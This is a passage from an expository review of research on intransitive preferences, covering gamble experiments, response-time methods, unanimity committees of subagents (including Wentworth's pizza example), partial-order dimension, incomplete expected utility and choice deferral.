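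Regenwetter and colleagues report that only one violation remained significant under the correct distribution. They counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. Iverson later took part in a Bayesian reanalysis that supported Tversky. Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out the main alternative explanation, that a person's ranking is always transitive but changes from one choice to the next.

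Their own reanalysis tested this rival with the triangle inequality. Six of the eight students had choice rates that violated the inequality, but only one student's violation was clearly too large to be due to chance.

### The same gambles with hundreds of people

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students with the original prizes and to another 327 with prizes 100 times as large. They did not preselect the students. Each student chose twice between every pair of gambles, with the positions swapped the second time, and saw the chances of winning as numbers.

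In both groups, most students chose the gamble with the higher chance of winning in all ten pairs. For seven of those pairs, the priority heuristic wrongly predicts that most would choose the gamble with the higher prize.

Few individuals followed the heuristic either. For gambles a, c and e, it predicts a over c, c over e, and e over a. Only five of the 417 students, and one of the 327, showed this cycle both times. As many showed the reverse cycle both times.

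In case the format mattered, Birnbaum and Gutierrez ran the experiment again with discs like Tversky's, adding the numbers for about half of the participants. They tested 321 students and 340 people recruited online, who were older and better educated. The table gives the results for a, c and e, with the share of cyclic preferences estimated by the true-and-error model:

| Group | People | Predicted cycle both times | Reverse cycle both times | Estimated share with cyclic preferences |
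|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, numbers only, original prizes | 417 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Students, numbers only, larger prizes | 327 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Students, discs (half also saw numbers) | 321 | 6 | 2 | 4% |
| Online, discs only | 201 | 7 | 0 | 6% |
| Online, discs and numbers | 139 | 1 | 0 | 1% |

Comparing only a, c and e can miss some intransitive preferences. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning, but not one of 2/24, ranks these three gambles transitively but has cycles that include the other gambles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez also looked for students in the first two groups who took the higher prize in all four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a, a pattern such a person would show. They found only 5 of 417 in the first group and 10 of 327 in the second.

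About 8% and 9% of the first two groups met Tversky's criterion for selecting students, which is looser, compared with 39% of the students he tested. With discs alone, the figure rose to 17% of students and 27% of the people recruited online. The display therefore seems to matter, but it can't explain the whole difference. In a 1987 study by Budescu and Weiss, 4 of 11 people who read the gambles as text on a screen met the criterion, though with so few people the true rate could be much lower.

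Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that some people see two similar discs as equal. These people would then use the wrong probabilities, so their choices could form cycles even if they weighed prizes against probabilities in the ordinary way instead of consulting one attribute at a time.

### Do people combine attributes?

A lexicographic semiorder makes another prediction that doesn't involve cycles. If two gambles offer the same chance of winning the larger prize, that chance cannot help the chooser decide between them. Changing it by the same amount in both gambles should therefore leave her choice unchanged. Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested this on the 321 students with two pairs of gambles:

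| Pair | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance | 5% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25 | 5% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25 |
| High chance | 95% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25 | 95% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25 |

The priority heuristic picks the safer gamble in both pairs, because the minimum gains differ by $2, which is more than a tenth of the largest prize. Someone who compares the largest prizes first picks the riskier gamble in both. But most students switched gambles between the pairs. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimate that 95% truly preferred the safer gamble when the chance was low and only 7% when it was high. Each pair came up twice, and 59% of students switched in this way both times.

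The 37 students who met Tversky's criterion are the most likely to have used the heuristic. Twenty-six of them switched without giving an inconsistent answer, and none chose the safer gamble all four times.

The priority heuristic fails on the high-chance pair. Brandstätter and colleagues could reply that it is meant only for gambles with similar expected values, but this pair's values are close enough to qualify ($4.20 against $6.95). The restriction does exclude the low-chance pair, where the safer gamble's expected value is more than twice the other's.

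The switch is also evidence against additive difference models that treat the chance of winning as a separate attribute, because that attribute adds nothing to the sum when both gambles have the same chance of winning. Regret theory allows the switch because it multiplies each difference in prizes by its probability.

Birnbaum had also tested two related predictions of lexicographic semiorders. One is that less important attributes can never outweigh a decisive difference on the most important one. The other is that several small changes that each leave a choice unaffected cannot reverse it when combined. Birnbaum and Gutierrez report that he found direct violations of the models in these tests.

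The priority heuristic can predict the better choice when most people make the worse one. In one problem, the first gamble pays $90 with probability 0.8, $13 with probability 0.1 and $12 with probability 0.1. The second pays $89 with probability 0.7, $88 with probability 0.1 and $11 with probability 0.2. The first gives at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more, and the heuristic predicts that people will choose it, because its worst prize is less likely. Yet 71% of 270 people chose the second. Its $88 prize seems to attract them, but that prize plays no part in the heuristic's prediction.

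### Many repetitions, and a dispute about how to read them

Two answers per pair are enough to estimate how common cycles are in a group, but too few to learn much about any one person. Regenwetter and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair from 18 students, without preselecting them. The students saw three sets of five gambles: Tversky's own, with prizes raised to match 2007 price levels; a set with equal expected values; and a set with prizes such as sandwiches, coffees and paperback books. The researchers put other choices between repetitions to make earlier answers harder to remember.

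Only one student's choice rates violated the triangle inequality significantly, in both sets of cash gambles. With 54 tests (18 students and three sets), chance would produce two or three false positives at the 5% level. But both of this student's violations were significant at the 1% level, so chance is not a very convincing explanation.

The test should easily detect anyone who follows the priority heuristic with only occasional mistakes. The same method did find significant violations in 4 of the 12 gray jays in Waite's experiment.

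The students still produced many cycles. One student's choices included 55 of a possible 200 cycles in a single set of gambles, about as many as tossing a coin for every choice would produce, but did not significantly violate the inequality.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but objected to the test. Someone who answers the same three questions in each of 100 sessions could choose x over y, y over z, and z over x in 66 sessions, and give the reverse cycle in the other 34. Every session would be cyclic, yet the overall choice rates would satisfy the triangle inequality, because 0.66 + 0.66 - 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1.

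This objection stems from a disagreement about what varies. Regenwetter and colleagues let the ranking change with every choice, so answers to different questions are independent even within a session, whereas in Birnbaum's true-and-error model only the errors are independent.

The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same answers. In Birnbaum's invented example, someone gives a particular cycle in 71 of 200 sessions. If her answers were independent, her choice rates would produce that cycle about 55 times. The rates satisfy the triangle inequality, so a test based on them detects no violation of transitivity. But a model in which she has the cyclic preference two thirds of the time, and errs in about a fifth of her choices, fits her answers almost perfectly, while the best version of that model without cyclic preferences fits them badly.

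Birnbaum argues that the assumption of independent errors fits real data better than the assumption of independent choices. If he is right, the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues rules out that people consistently use one cyclic rule, but not that they use it some of the time or alternate between different cycles. Nobody can settle the question for Tversky's students, because the surviving records do not show which of their answers occurred together.

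### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, try to separate preferences from noise by looking at how quickly people choose. People tend to choose more slowly and less consistently when they like two options about equally, so a fast choice should be better evidence of a preference than a slow one.

In their model, each time the chooser compares x with y she has a momentary strength of preference, s, which is positive if it favours x and negative if it favours y. She picks the option that s favours, and she picks faster the further s is from zero. Her underlying preference, v(x,y), is the average of s over many comparisons.

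A preference for x over y is revealed if, at every possible deadline, the choices made by then include at least as many for x as for y. In symbols, for every time t,

p(x,y) F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) F(y,x)(t)

where F(x,y)(t) is the share of her choices of x that she makes by time t. If x is strictly ahead at some deadline, the preference is strict.

To see why this works, take any level a above zero. Because speed depends only on the size of s, there is a deadline that only choices with a strength of at least a can meet. If x is level or ahead at that deadline, then strengths beyond a in favour of x are at least as common as equally large ones in favour of y. This holds for every a, and the average strength is the sum of these differences over all levels:

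v(x,y) = ∫ [P(s > a) - P(s < -a)] da, for a from 0 to infinity

No term in the sum is negative, so v(x,y) cannot be negative. The argument holds for noise of any shape, even lopsided, as long as it averages zero, and the shape can differ between pairs.

### Why randomly drawn criteria cannot produce a revealed cycle

A chooser who lets one randomly drawn criterion decide may violate weak stochastic transitivity, but she cannot produce a revealed cycle if the model's assumptions hold. Suppose she draws criterion k with probability q_k, and it gives option x the utility u_k(x). Her average strength of preference for x over y is then

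v(x,y) = Σ q_k [u_k(x) - u_k(y)] = U(x) - U(y)

where U(x) is the average utility that her criteria give to x. Around any cycle, these averages cancel:

[U(x) - U(y)] + [U(y) - U(z)] + [U(z) - U(x)] = 0

A revealed cycle would need all three terms to be at least zero and one of them to be positive, which is impossible. Adding noise that averages zero doesn't change this.

The three universities show what happens instead. Suppose the chooser draws research, teaching or impact with equal chances, and decides faster when the difference in marks is larger:

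| Comparison | Winner of most choices | Margins of its wins | Margin of its loss | Revealed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | 1 and 1 | 6 | None |
| y against z | y | 4 and 4 | 2 | y over z |
| z against x | z | 2 and 1 | 5 | None |

She picks x over y two thirds of the time, but those choices are slow because x leads by only one mark. Her fastest choices all go to y, because it leads by six marks on teaching. Y is ahead at an early deadline and x is ahead at a late one, so the method reveals no preference. A majority chooser with the same three criteria would prefer x. If the majority chooser's occasional errors were slow, the method would reveal that preference and the rest of the majority chooser's cycle.

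Strictly, the model also requires the possible strengths to form a continuous range, which they don't for a chooser with exactly three sets of marks. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues meet this requirement in their example by adding a little noise to each criterion. The cancelling argument doesn't depend on the requirement.

The method assumes that every criterion follows the same relation between strength and speed. Suppose instead that the chooser takes the same time whichever criterion she draws and however large the difference is. At every deadline, x then leads y by two to one, y leads z, and z leads x. We would infer a cyclic preference in someone whose rankings are all transitive. Strong evidence shows that people are slower on hard choices than on easy ones, but the model has a stricter requirement. The same relation must hold for each momentary judgement about the same pair, even if one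 judgement rests on a price she can read at a glance and the next on something she has to work out.

### What the response times reveal

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with cash gambles. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), 60 people chose between 20 pairs of gambles. They saw each pair 12 times in each of four conditions (two kinds of display, each with and without a four-second time limit). In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people in a brain scanner chose 20 times between each pair from a set of five gambles.

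| Average per person | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a revealed preference | 56.7% | 77.0% |
| Possible cycles in which every pair was revealed | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those that were intransitive | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Possible cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |

The 19.2% and 13.8% are percentages of only those possible cycles for which the method gave an answer on every pair. This excludes almost four fifths of the possible cycles in the first dataset. The revealed violations make up roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the first dataset and 7% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat these violations as a lower limit and see little reason to think that choices are more transitive in the excluded cycles.

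The intransitive share varied widely across people. It ranged from 2% to 40% in the first dataset and from zero to 50% in the second, where the median was 9%.

Two participants in the scanner experiment show how the method differs from counting choices. One chose $500 at 29% over $475 at 32% in 55% of trials, the $475 gamble over $450 at 35% in 80%, and the $450 gamble over the $500 gamble in 60%. These rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, but the last preference failed the response-time condition, so the result is inconclusive under the method. Another participant chose $400 at 41% over $425 at 38% in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over $450 at 35% in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60%. All three preferences passed, so this counts as a revealed cycle.

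The 65% and 60% in the second case are only 13 and 12 choices out of 20. Someone with no preference who tossed a coin each time would have a 13% chance of choosing a given option at least 13 times, and a 25% chance of choosing it at least 12 times. The theorem concerns a person's true choice rates and response times, but the researchers have only a small sample of each. They check whether the estimated difference stays on one side of zero, without allowing for sampling error.

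Sampling error could matter quite a lot. Suppose someone tosses a coin for every choice and her speed is unrelated to the result. With 20 choices per pair, one option will be level or ahead at every deadline in 35% of pairs. With 12 choices, as in each condition of the first experiment, the figure is 45%. (These figures ignore the smoothing that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply to the response times.) A quarter of her fully revealed sets of three would be cycles, or about 1% of all her sets of three with 20 choices per pair and about 2% with 12. Pure coin-tossing therefore can't explain the 7% in the scanner experiment, but luck could account for a good part of the 4% in the first.

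The 43% of pairs in the first dataset without a revealed preference point to the same problem. If the noise in people's choices were symmetric, or if people chose as the standard drift-diffusion model of decision-making assumes, one option in every pair would meet the condition for a revealed preference given enough data. So either the noise is often asymmetric, or the samples are too small to show the pattern reliably.

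Alós-Ferrer and colleagues checked for inattention. They found similar rates of revealed violations in the first and second halves of the sessions, and with and without a time limit. But similar rates do not show that the same people repeated the same cycles. Such repetition would be stronger evidence, because cycles that arise by chance would seldom recur.

### Which way the cycles run

Some of the most common cycles in the scanner experiment run in the direction Tversky predicted, and one fits the priority heuristic exactly. In that cycle, participants chose a 35% chance of $450 over a 38% chance of $425, the $425 gamble over a 41% chance of $400, the $400 gamble over a 29% chance of $500, and the $500 gamble over the $450 gamble.

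In the other experiment, the most common short cycle runs the opposite way. Participants preferred an 11/24 chance of $20.35 to a 10/24 chance of $21.62, and preferred that gamble to a 9/24 chance of $22.89, each time for the better chance of winning. But they preferred the $22.89 gamble to the $20.35 one, for the larger prize. A lexicographic semiorder can produce this cycle if the chooser looks at the prize first and ignores differences of about a dollar. The priority heuristic picks the higher prize in all three pairs, so it cannot produce the cycle.

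Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the general pattern as a series of small trades that people accept one at a time and then undo with one large trade. This pattern is consistent with a threshold rule, but also with an additive difference model in which a large difference counts for more, or less, than the sum of the small ones that make it up.

### Different answers from the same thirty people

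Other researchers have analysed the scanner data without response times, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise their results. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) compared several models for each person. Models that allow intransitive preferences fitted best for 7 of the 30 people, a single fixed ranking with occasional errors for 8, and a changing transitive ranking for 6. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) found that a simplified version of Tversky's additive difference model described 14 of the 30 well.

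The counts of seven and 14 measure different things. Brown and colleagues looked for the best model for each person, while Ranyard and colleagues tested whether one model fit well enough. A model that can produce cycles may also fit someone who has few or none, so 14 good fits do not mean that 14 people had cyclic preferences.

Both figures are far above the 1% to 6% that Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated. They had many more participants, but each made only two choices per pair, and the estimates cover a single set of three gambles. A person whose many answers sometimes form a cycle among five gambles can count as intransitive in the scanner data but not in those estimates. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) also concluded that no single model fits everyone, and that most people, but not all, seem to have transitive preferences.

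The evidence is strongest against the priority heuristic, which predicted the wrong majority choice in seven of ten pairs in every group that Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested, more than 1,400 people in all. The lexicographic semiorder is harder to refute, since each person may have her own order of attributes and her own threshold. It also fails to describe how most people choose between gambles, because the chance of winning changes how much a prize matters to them. It could still describe how a small minority choose, or what some people do when they can't easily see a difference.

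Additive difference models fit many people's choices between gambles with a single prize, but versions that treat probability as a separate attribute fail when gambles have two prizes. People may compare differences only when the options are simple.

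## How a unanimity requirement produces gaps instead of cycles

Majority rule and threshold rules can produce cycles because different criteria determine different comparisons. Under the unanimity rule, every preference must be acceptable on every criterion. If each criterion's ranking is transitive, including its ties, the chooser's preferences are transitive too.

To see why, suppose she prefers x to y and y to z:

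1. No criterion ranks x below y, and none ranks y below z. Each criterion is transitive, so none ranks x below z.
2. At least one criterion ranks x above y. That criterion doesn't rank y below z, so it ranks x above z.

These are the two things the rule requires, so she prefers x to z. A cycle is therefore impossible, because following it all the way round would mean that she preferred x to itself. (Schumm's boxes of ornaments escape the proof at the first step, because ties between balls of the same colour are not transitive.)

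A gap appears whenever one criterion ranks x above y and another ranks y above x. Even if 99 criteria favour x by a wide margin and one slightly favours y, the chooser has no preference between them. The rule avoids cycles by leaving unranked any pair on which the criteria disagree, and there can be many such pairs.

With k independent criteria that rank two options at random, all of them agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^k, which is only 25% for three criteria. Agreement between the criteria helps less than one might expect. Suppose again that each criterion follows a common ranking with probability q and otherwise picks one at random. The share of pairs with a gap is then

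1 - ((1 + q)/2)^k - ((1 - q)/2)^k

The table compares these gaps with the majority cycles that the same criteria would produce. It reports gaps as a percentage of pairs and cycles as a percentage of sets of three options.

| q | Gaps, 3 criteria | Gaps, 5 criteria | Majority cycles, 3 criteria | Majority cycles, 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 94% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 76% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
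| 0.8 | 27% | 41% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Each added criterion can disagree with the others and leave a pair unranked, so gaps become more common even when the criteria mostly agree. With 20 criteria and q = 0.8, the chooser would have a preference in only 12% of pairs.

### Wentworth's pizza example

Wentworth's 2019 argument starts with an agent choosing a pizza. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either one alone. It won't trade mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom. An indifferent agent would accept either swap if it were free.

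Wentworth models the agent as two subagents, each with a veto. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni:

| Pizza | Pepperoni subagent | Mushroom subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The agent never accepts a trade that lowers either score. The mushroom subagent blocks the trade from mushroom to pepperoni, the pepperoni subagent blocks the reverse, and neither blocks adding a topping.

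One could also put the pizzas on a single scale, with cheese at 0, pepperoni at 1, mushroom at 2 and both at 3. This scale agrees with every preference the agent has, but so does the same scale with pepperoni and mushroom swapped. Wentworth objects that any such scale treats the gap as a hidden preference that the observer hasn't discovered yet, but the committee has no such preference.

Wentworth also claims that a unanimous committee can represent any consistent (acyclic) preferences. Acyclic preferences need not be transitive, so this is true only of those that are, because a unanimous committee's preferences are always transitive. Wentworth's definition meets this condition. He draws preferences as arrows and counts the agent as preferring one option to another whenever a chain of arrows leads from the second to the first, which makes the preferences transitive.

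Wentworth also applies the model to choosers whose preferences depend on how they reached their present position. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. She can't move directly between them, so he treats the pair as a gap. His main example is a financial market, where past trades determine how much wealth each trader has. The traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has a gap between any two distributions. He concludes that a market has no utility function in general, although a reader who later searched the economics literature with a colleague found no published proof general enough to show it.

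Splitting states can make almost any behaviour fit a committee model. One reader described an agent that stops liking each topping as soon as it has tried it and then prefers any it hasn't tried. Wentworth answered that a committee could represent this, given a separate state for each combination of the current topping and the toppings tried so far. With ten toppings, this preference for novelty would require 5,120 states. He thought it would be better to model the agent as learning about the toppings.

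### From gaps back to a committee

The mathematics behind the claim is much older. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, studied partial orders, which are transitive, never put an option above itself, and may leave some pairs unranked. They proved that every partial order consists of exactly those comparisons on which some collection of complete rankings agrees. (If the chooser is indifferent between two options, we can treat them as one.)

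For a finite set of options, one can build the rankings step by step. If there is a gap between options a and b, one can add a preference for a over b, along with everything that follows from it by transitivity. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would need a chain of preferences leading from b to a, and the chooser would then already have preferred b to a. Filling the remaining gaps in the same way produces a complete ranking that keeps all the original preferences and has a above b. A second ranking can be built with b above a, and the same can be done for every other gap. All the rankings include the original preferences, and at least two of them order each gap's options differently, so a unanimity committee made up of these rankings has exactly the chooser's preferences.

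This construction uses up to two rankings for each gap, which is usually far more than necessary. The smallest number of rankings that can produce the same preferences is called their order dimension. For the four pizzas, the order dimension is two. One ranking puts the pizza with both toppings first, followed by pepperoni, mushroom, and cheese, and the other swaps pepperoni and mushroom.

The order dimension can be lower than the number of criteria the chooser has. In the rotated profile, three criteria leave a gap between every pair of universities. The two rankings xyz and zyx also disagree about every pair, so they leave the same gaps. Nobody can tell from the chooser's preferences that there are three criteria, or what any of them ranks first.

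Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that with four or more options, the order dimension is at most half the number of options (reported in Bogart and Trotter, 1973, *Maximal Dimensional Partially Ordered Sets II*). An example that Dushnik and Miller gave in terms of sets reaches this limit. In a pizza version of it, there are four toppings and eight pizzas, four with a single topping and four with all the toppings except one. The agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the other's toppings and at least one more.

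The committee's preferences have a gap between the pizza with only olives and the pizza with everything except olives, so some member must rank the olive pizza higher. The same is true for each of the other toppings. But one member can't do this for both olives and onions, because its ranking would contain a cycle. It would rank olives alone above everything except olives, which it must rank above onions alone because that pizza includes onions. It would also rank onions alone above everything except onions, which it must rank above olives alone because that pizza includes olives. Each topping therefore needs its own member, so the eight pizzas, two for each of four toppings, need four members.

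Few preferences require this many members. Bogart and Trotter prove that for eight options, or any larger even number, only preferences with this structure reach the limit. A menu with every possible combination of ten toppings has 1,024 pizzas, but ten members are still enough, one for each topping. One of Wentworth's readers worried that a committee with preferences over whole states of the world might need more subagents than the world has atoms. Another replied that human preferences are not a random sample of partial orders and probably depend on a limited number of features. If so, the committee could be small, as in the pizza example.

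### Lotteries

The standard theory of preferences over lotteries comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if someone's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity, she ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function. They conceded that people may not always be able to decide between two options, and suggested that a theory without completeness would need a utility with many dimensions, but they did not develop such a theory.

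Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of this kind with a single function. Write E_p(u) for the expected value of the function u under lottery p. Aumann looked for a u such that

- if the chooser prefers p to q, then E_p(u) > E_q(u);
- if she is indifferent between them, then E_p(u) = E_q(u).

These conditions work in one direction only. If p has the higher expected value, she may prefer p, or there may be a gap. In the pizza example, adding the two subagents' scores gives a suitable function, with cheese at 0, pepperoni and mushroom at 1 each, and both at 2. But the tie between pepperoni and mushroom looks just like indifference. (One of the theorems was also false as it stood. In his 1964 correction, Aumann showed that it holds under a stronger continuity assumption, or when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.)

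A set of functions preserves the gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that under certain axioms there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

This is the unanimity rule, with an expected-utility maximiser in each seat. A 2002 manuscript of the paper sets out the axioms:

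- Preorder: every lottery is at least as good as itself, and "at least as good as" is transitive.
- Independence: if p is at least as good as q, this remains true after mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if two sequences of lotteries converge, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

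The prizes must also form a compact metric space. Any finite list of prizes qualifies, and so does the set of all sums of money from $0 to $100. The result doesn't extend to every set of prizes. Leonetti (2025) gives exact conditions for lotteries over a countable set of prizes and shows that the same characterisation fails when the set is uncountable.

Choices between lotteries contain more information about the members than choices between certain outcomes do. Compare the original pizza committee with one whose members like both toppings but have different favourites:

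| Pizza | Original committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.8 |
| Mushroom | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 1 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 1.2 and 1.2 |

The two committees have the same preferences over the four pizzas, but they differ when choosing between a pepperoni pizza and a coin toss that yields either both toppings or plain cheese. In the original committee, the toss is worth 0.5 to each member, so the pepperoni subagent favours the pizza and the mushroom subagent favours the toss, which leaves the committee with a gap between the two options. In the second committee, the toss is worth 0.6 to each member, and both favour the pizza.

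Even complete knowledge of someone's preferences over lotteries doesn't identify the committee members. Adding a third member whose utility is a weighted average of the first two members' utilities changes nothing, because the third ranks any two lotteries the same way as the first two whenever they agree. Rescaling a member's utility or adding a constant to it also has no effect. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets of utilities represent the same preferences only if these operations, together with taking limits, generate the same larger set from both.

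Wentworth's argument covered only choices without uncertainty. He conjectured that any system that can't be exploited would also behave like a committee under uncertainty, and a reader pointed him to a theorem by Dubra and colleagues. Their theorem yields such a committee, but it assumes independence and continuity instead of deriving them from the premise that the system can't be exploited.

### Members with different beliefs

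Committee members who want the same thing can still disagree because they expect different outcomes. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, used this idea to interpret the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. In Bewley's model, the chooser has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. She prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set.

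Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 30% and 60%, and she cares only about expected money. A ticket that pays $10 if it rains is worth $3 under the lowest probability and $6 under the highest. At a price of $4, she won't buy the ticket, because it might be worth only $3. If she already owns one, she won't sell it for $4 either, because it might be worth $6. If she had a single probability instead of a range, she would be willing to either buy or sell at any given price.

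The unanimity rule implies that she has no preference between $4 and the ticket, but it doesn't determine whether she would trade one for the other. To explain why she refuses both trades, Bewley adds an inertia assumption that she accepts an alternative to the status quo only if she prefers it. Wentworth makes the same assumption when he reads "no preference" as keeping what one has.

### Whether the members exist

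These theorems show that a committee could have the chooser's preferences, not that the chooser contains a committee. One objector on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate over Wentworth's argument, pointed out that missing information or limited computation can leave an agent with the same gaps. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, lists other sources of incompleteness besides multiple selves, including uncertainty about one's own tastes and an observer's incomplete knowledge of what someone prefers.

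A chess program can have such gaps without any internal conflict. Suppose it has time to estimate each move's value only to within a range, and it prefers one move to another only if the first move's lowest possible value is above the second's highest. There is then a gap between any two moves whose ranges overlap. A unanimous committee can represent these preferences, with one member for each combination of values the moves might have, even though the program has a single goal and no parts that favor different moves.

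More time would distinguish the two cases. The program's gaps close as it narrows its estimates, but two subagents that want different toppings may disagree just as much after thinking longer about the pizzas. So a gap that persists when the chooser has all the relevant facts and plenty of time is better evidence of conflicting criteria than a gap in a quick choice, though it doesn't show that the criteria are separate agents.

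Wentworth took the argument as a theoretical basis for the idea that humans have many subagents that negotiate over what to do, and he bet that a complete map of a brain would look more like several optimisers than one. A reader objected that theories of inner subagents usually involve something more substantial than incomplete preferences.

In reply, Wentworth compared acyclic preferences to an electric field, in which moving an electron between two points takes the same energy along every path. Most conceivable fields lack this property, and most conceivable behaviour would contain cycles, so the model does rule things out, which answers the objection that a committee could represent anything. But the chess program's preferences are also acyclic, so the reply doesn't help to show that a chooser with acyclic preferences has subagents.

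His second reply, about evolution, was that a mind built from subagents can change its configuration without starting to waste resources, whereas a small change to another kind of mind would probably introduce cycles. He conjectured that committee-like behaviour seldom evolves without a committee-like architecture. He gave no evidence for this, and the reasoning assumes that the subagents have vetoes. If they vote by majority instead, the mind can have cycles.

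After working through examples, another critic similarly argued that the results seemed to come entirely from the unanimity requirement, not from the subagents. With other rules, subagents can produce practically any pattern of preferences. Wentworth agreed that the results depend mostly on how the subagents interact. He added that a system can behave like a unanimous committee without looking like one. In a market, every trader has a veto, but each cares only about his own goods and has no reason to block other people's trades. He suggested that in humans, a subagent would usually have a veto over decisions that directly affect what it cares about. He thought this described fairly well how people respond when asked to trade off something they hold sacred.

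It is less clear that the veto describes ordinary inner conflict. One reader suggested that a majority or plurality of subagents might decide what gets a person's attention, and that people who often act against their own better judgement seem to have tugs-of-war between groups of subagents. Another defended the model by counting only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision, but admitted that this was a little handwavy. If we can decide which subagents were strong enough only after seeing the choice, the model fits every outcome. Testing it requires an independent way to identify the subagents with a veto, such as asking people beforehand which considerations they refuse to trade away.

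A reader also asked what the agent would do if it had neither pizza and had to take one, and how close it would have to get to the mushroom pizza to count as having it. Wentworth replied that the answer depends on internal structure that the preferences leave out. He considered this acceptable for markets, where the undetermined choices are mostly between distributions of wealth that outsiders don't see. But a person choosing between two jobs usually has neither yet, and others can see which one she chooses.

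## What people do when they may decline to choose

Most experiments on cycles made people pick one of two options every time. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) quotes a warning from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on games and decisions that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". If that is right, some of the cycles in those experiments may come from pairs that subjects could not rank, and a chooser who requires unanimity could look like one who follows the majority.

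### How forced choice turns gaps into cycles

Suppose someone has a gap between two universities, x and y. A third option, x-minus, is slightly worse than x on every criterion, but not by enough to put it below y on all of them. She prefers x to x-minus and has a gap between x-minus and y. If she has to choose anyway and tosses a coin for each gap, four results are equally likely:

| x-minus against y | x against y | Her choices, with x over x-minus |
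|---|---|---|
| x-minus | x | Ranking: x, x-minus, y |
| y | x | Ranking: x, y, x-minus |
| y | y | Ranking: y, x, x-minus |
| x-minus | y | Cycle: x over x-minus, x-minus over y, y over x |

A quarter of the time, her choices form a cycle, although her preferences contain none. The cycle always runs in the same direction because she never takes x-minus over x. So cycles that all run one way can come from coin tosses when one option is better than another on every criterion. (This doesn't explain May's result, because in a rotated profile coin tosses favour neither direction.)

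If she were instead indifferent between x and y and her preferences were transitive, she would prefer y to x-minus. She would then toss a coin only between x and y, and neither result would complete a cycle. Majority rule can't produce the cycle either, because every criterion that ranks x-minus above y also ranks x above y.

Repeating the questions helps if she tosses a new coin each time and the experimenter uses the right test. She then chooses x-minus over y half the time and y over x half the time, but never x-minus over x. These rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, so her preferences would seem cyclic by that test. They satisfy the triangle inequality at its limit, since 1/2 + 1/2 - 0 = 1. But she may remember how she settled each gap, or settle it by habit. If people toss one coin for each gap and stick to the result, a quarter of them will repeat the cycle in every session,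 and the true-and-error model will classify it as a real preference.

Someone might have a preference only when her criteria are unanimous, but pick the option that more criteria favor when she has to choose. Her forced choices would then match those of a majority committee on every pair, so an experimenter has to let her decline to choose in order to distinguish her from such a committee.

### What each rule predicts

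When people may decline to choose, a majority committee should still produce cycles, because it ranks every pair of options in a rotated profile. A unanimity committee should decline when its criteria conflict, and its other choices should contain no cycles. The prediction for unanimity depends on an assumption like Bewley's, that a chooser who cannot rank two options will decline if she can.

A fall in the number of cycles isn't enough to confirm the unanimity prediction. A cycle of three requires an answer to all three questions, so people who skip questions at random will also produce fewer cycles. If they skip one question in six, they answer all three in (5/6)³, or 58%, of cases, and the number of cycles falls by 42% even if their preferences haven't changed. Experimenters therefore have to compare people who decline with a chooser who answers the same questions at random.

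### Choosing between headsets

Costa-Gomes and colleagues made this comparison in two experiments at the University of St Andrews. They selected five headsets with similar prices but different strengths and showed participants every menu of two to five. One group had to pick a headset from each menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

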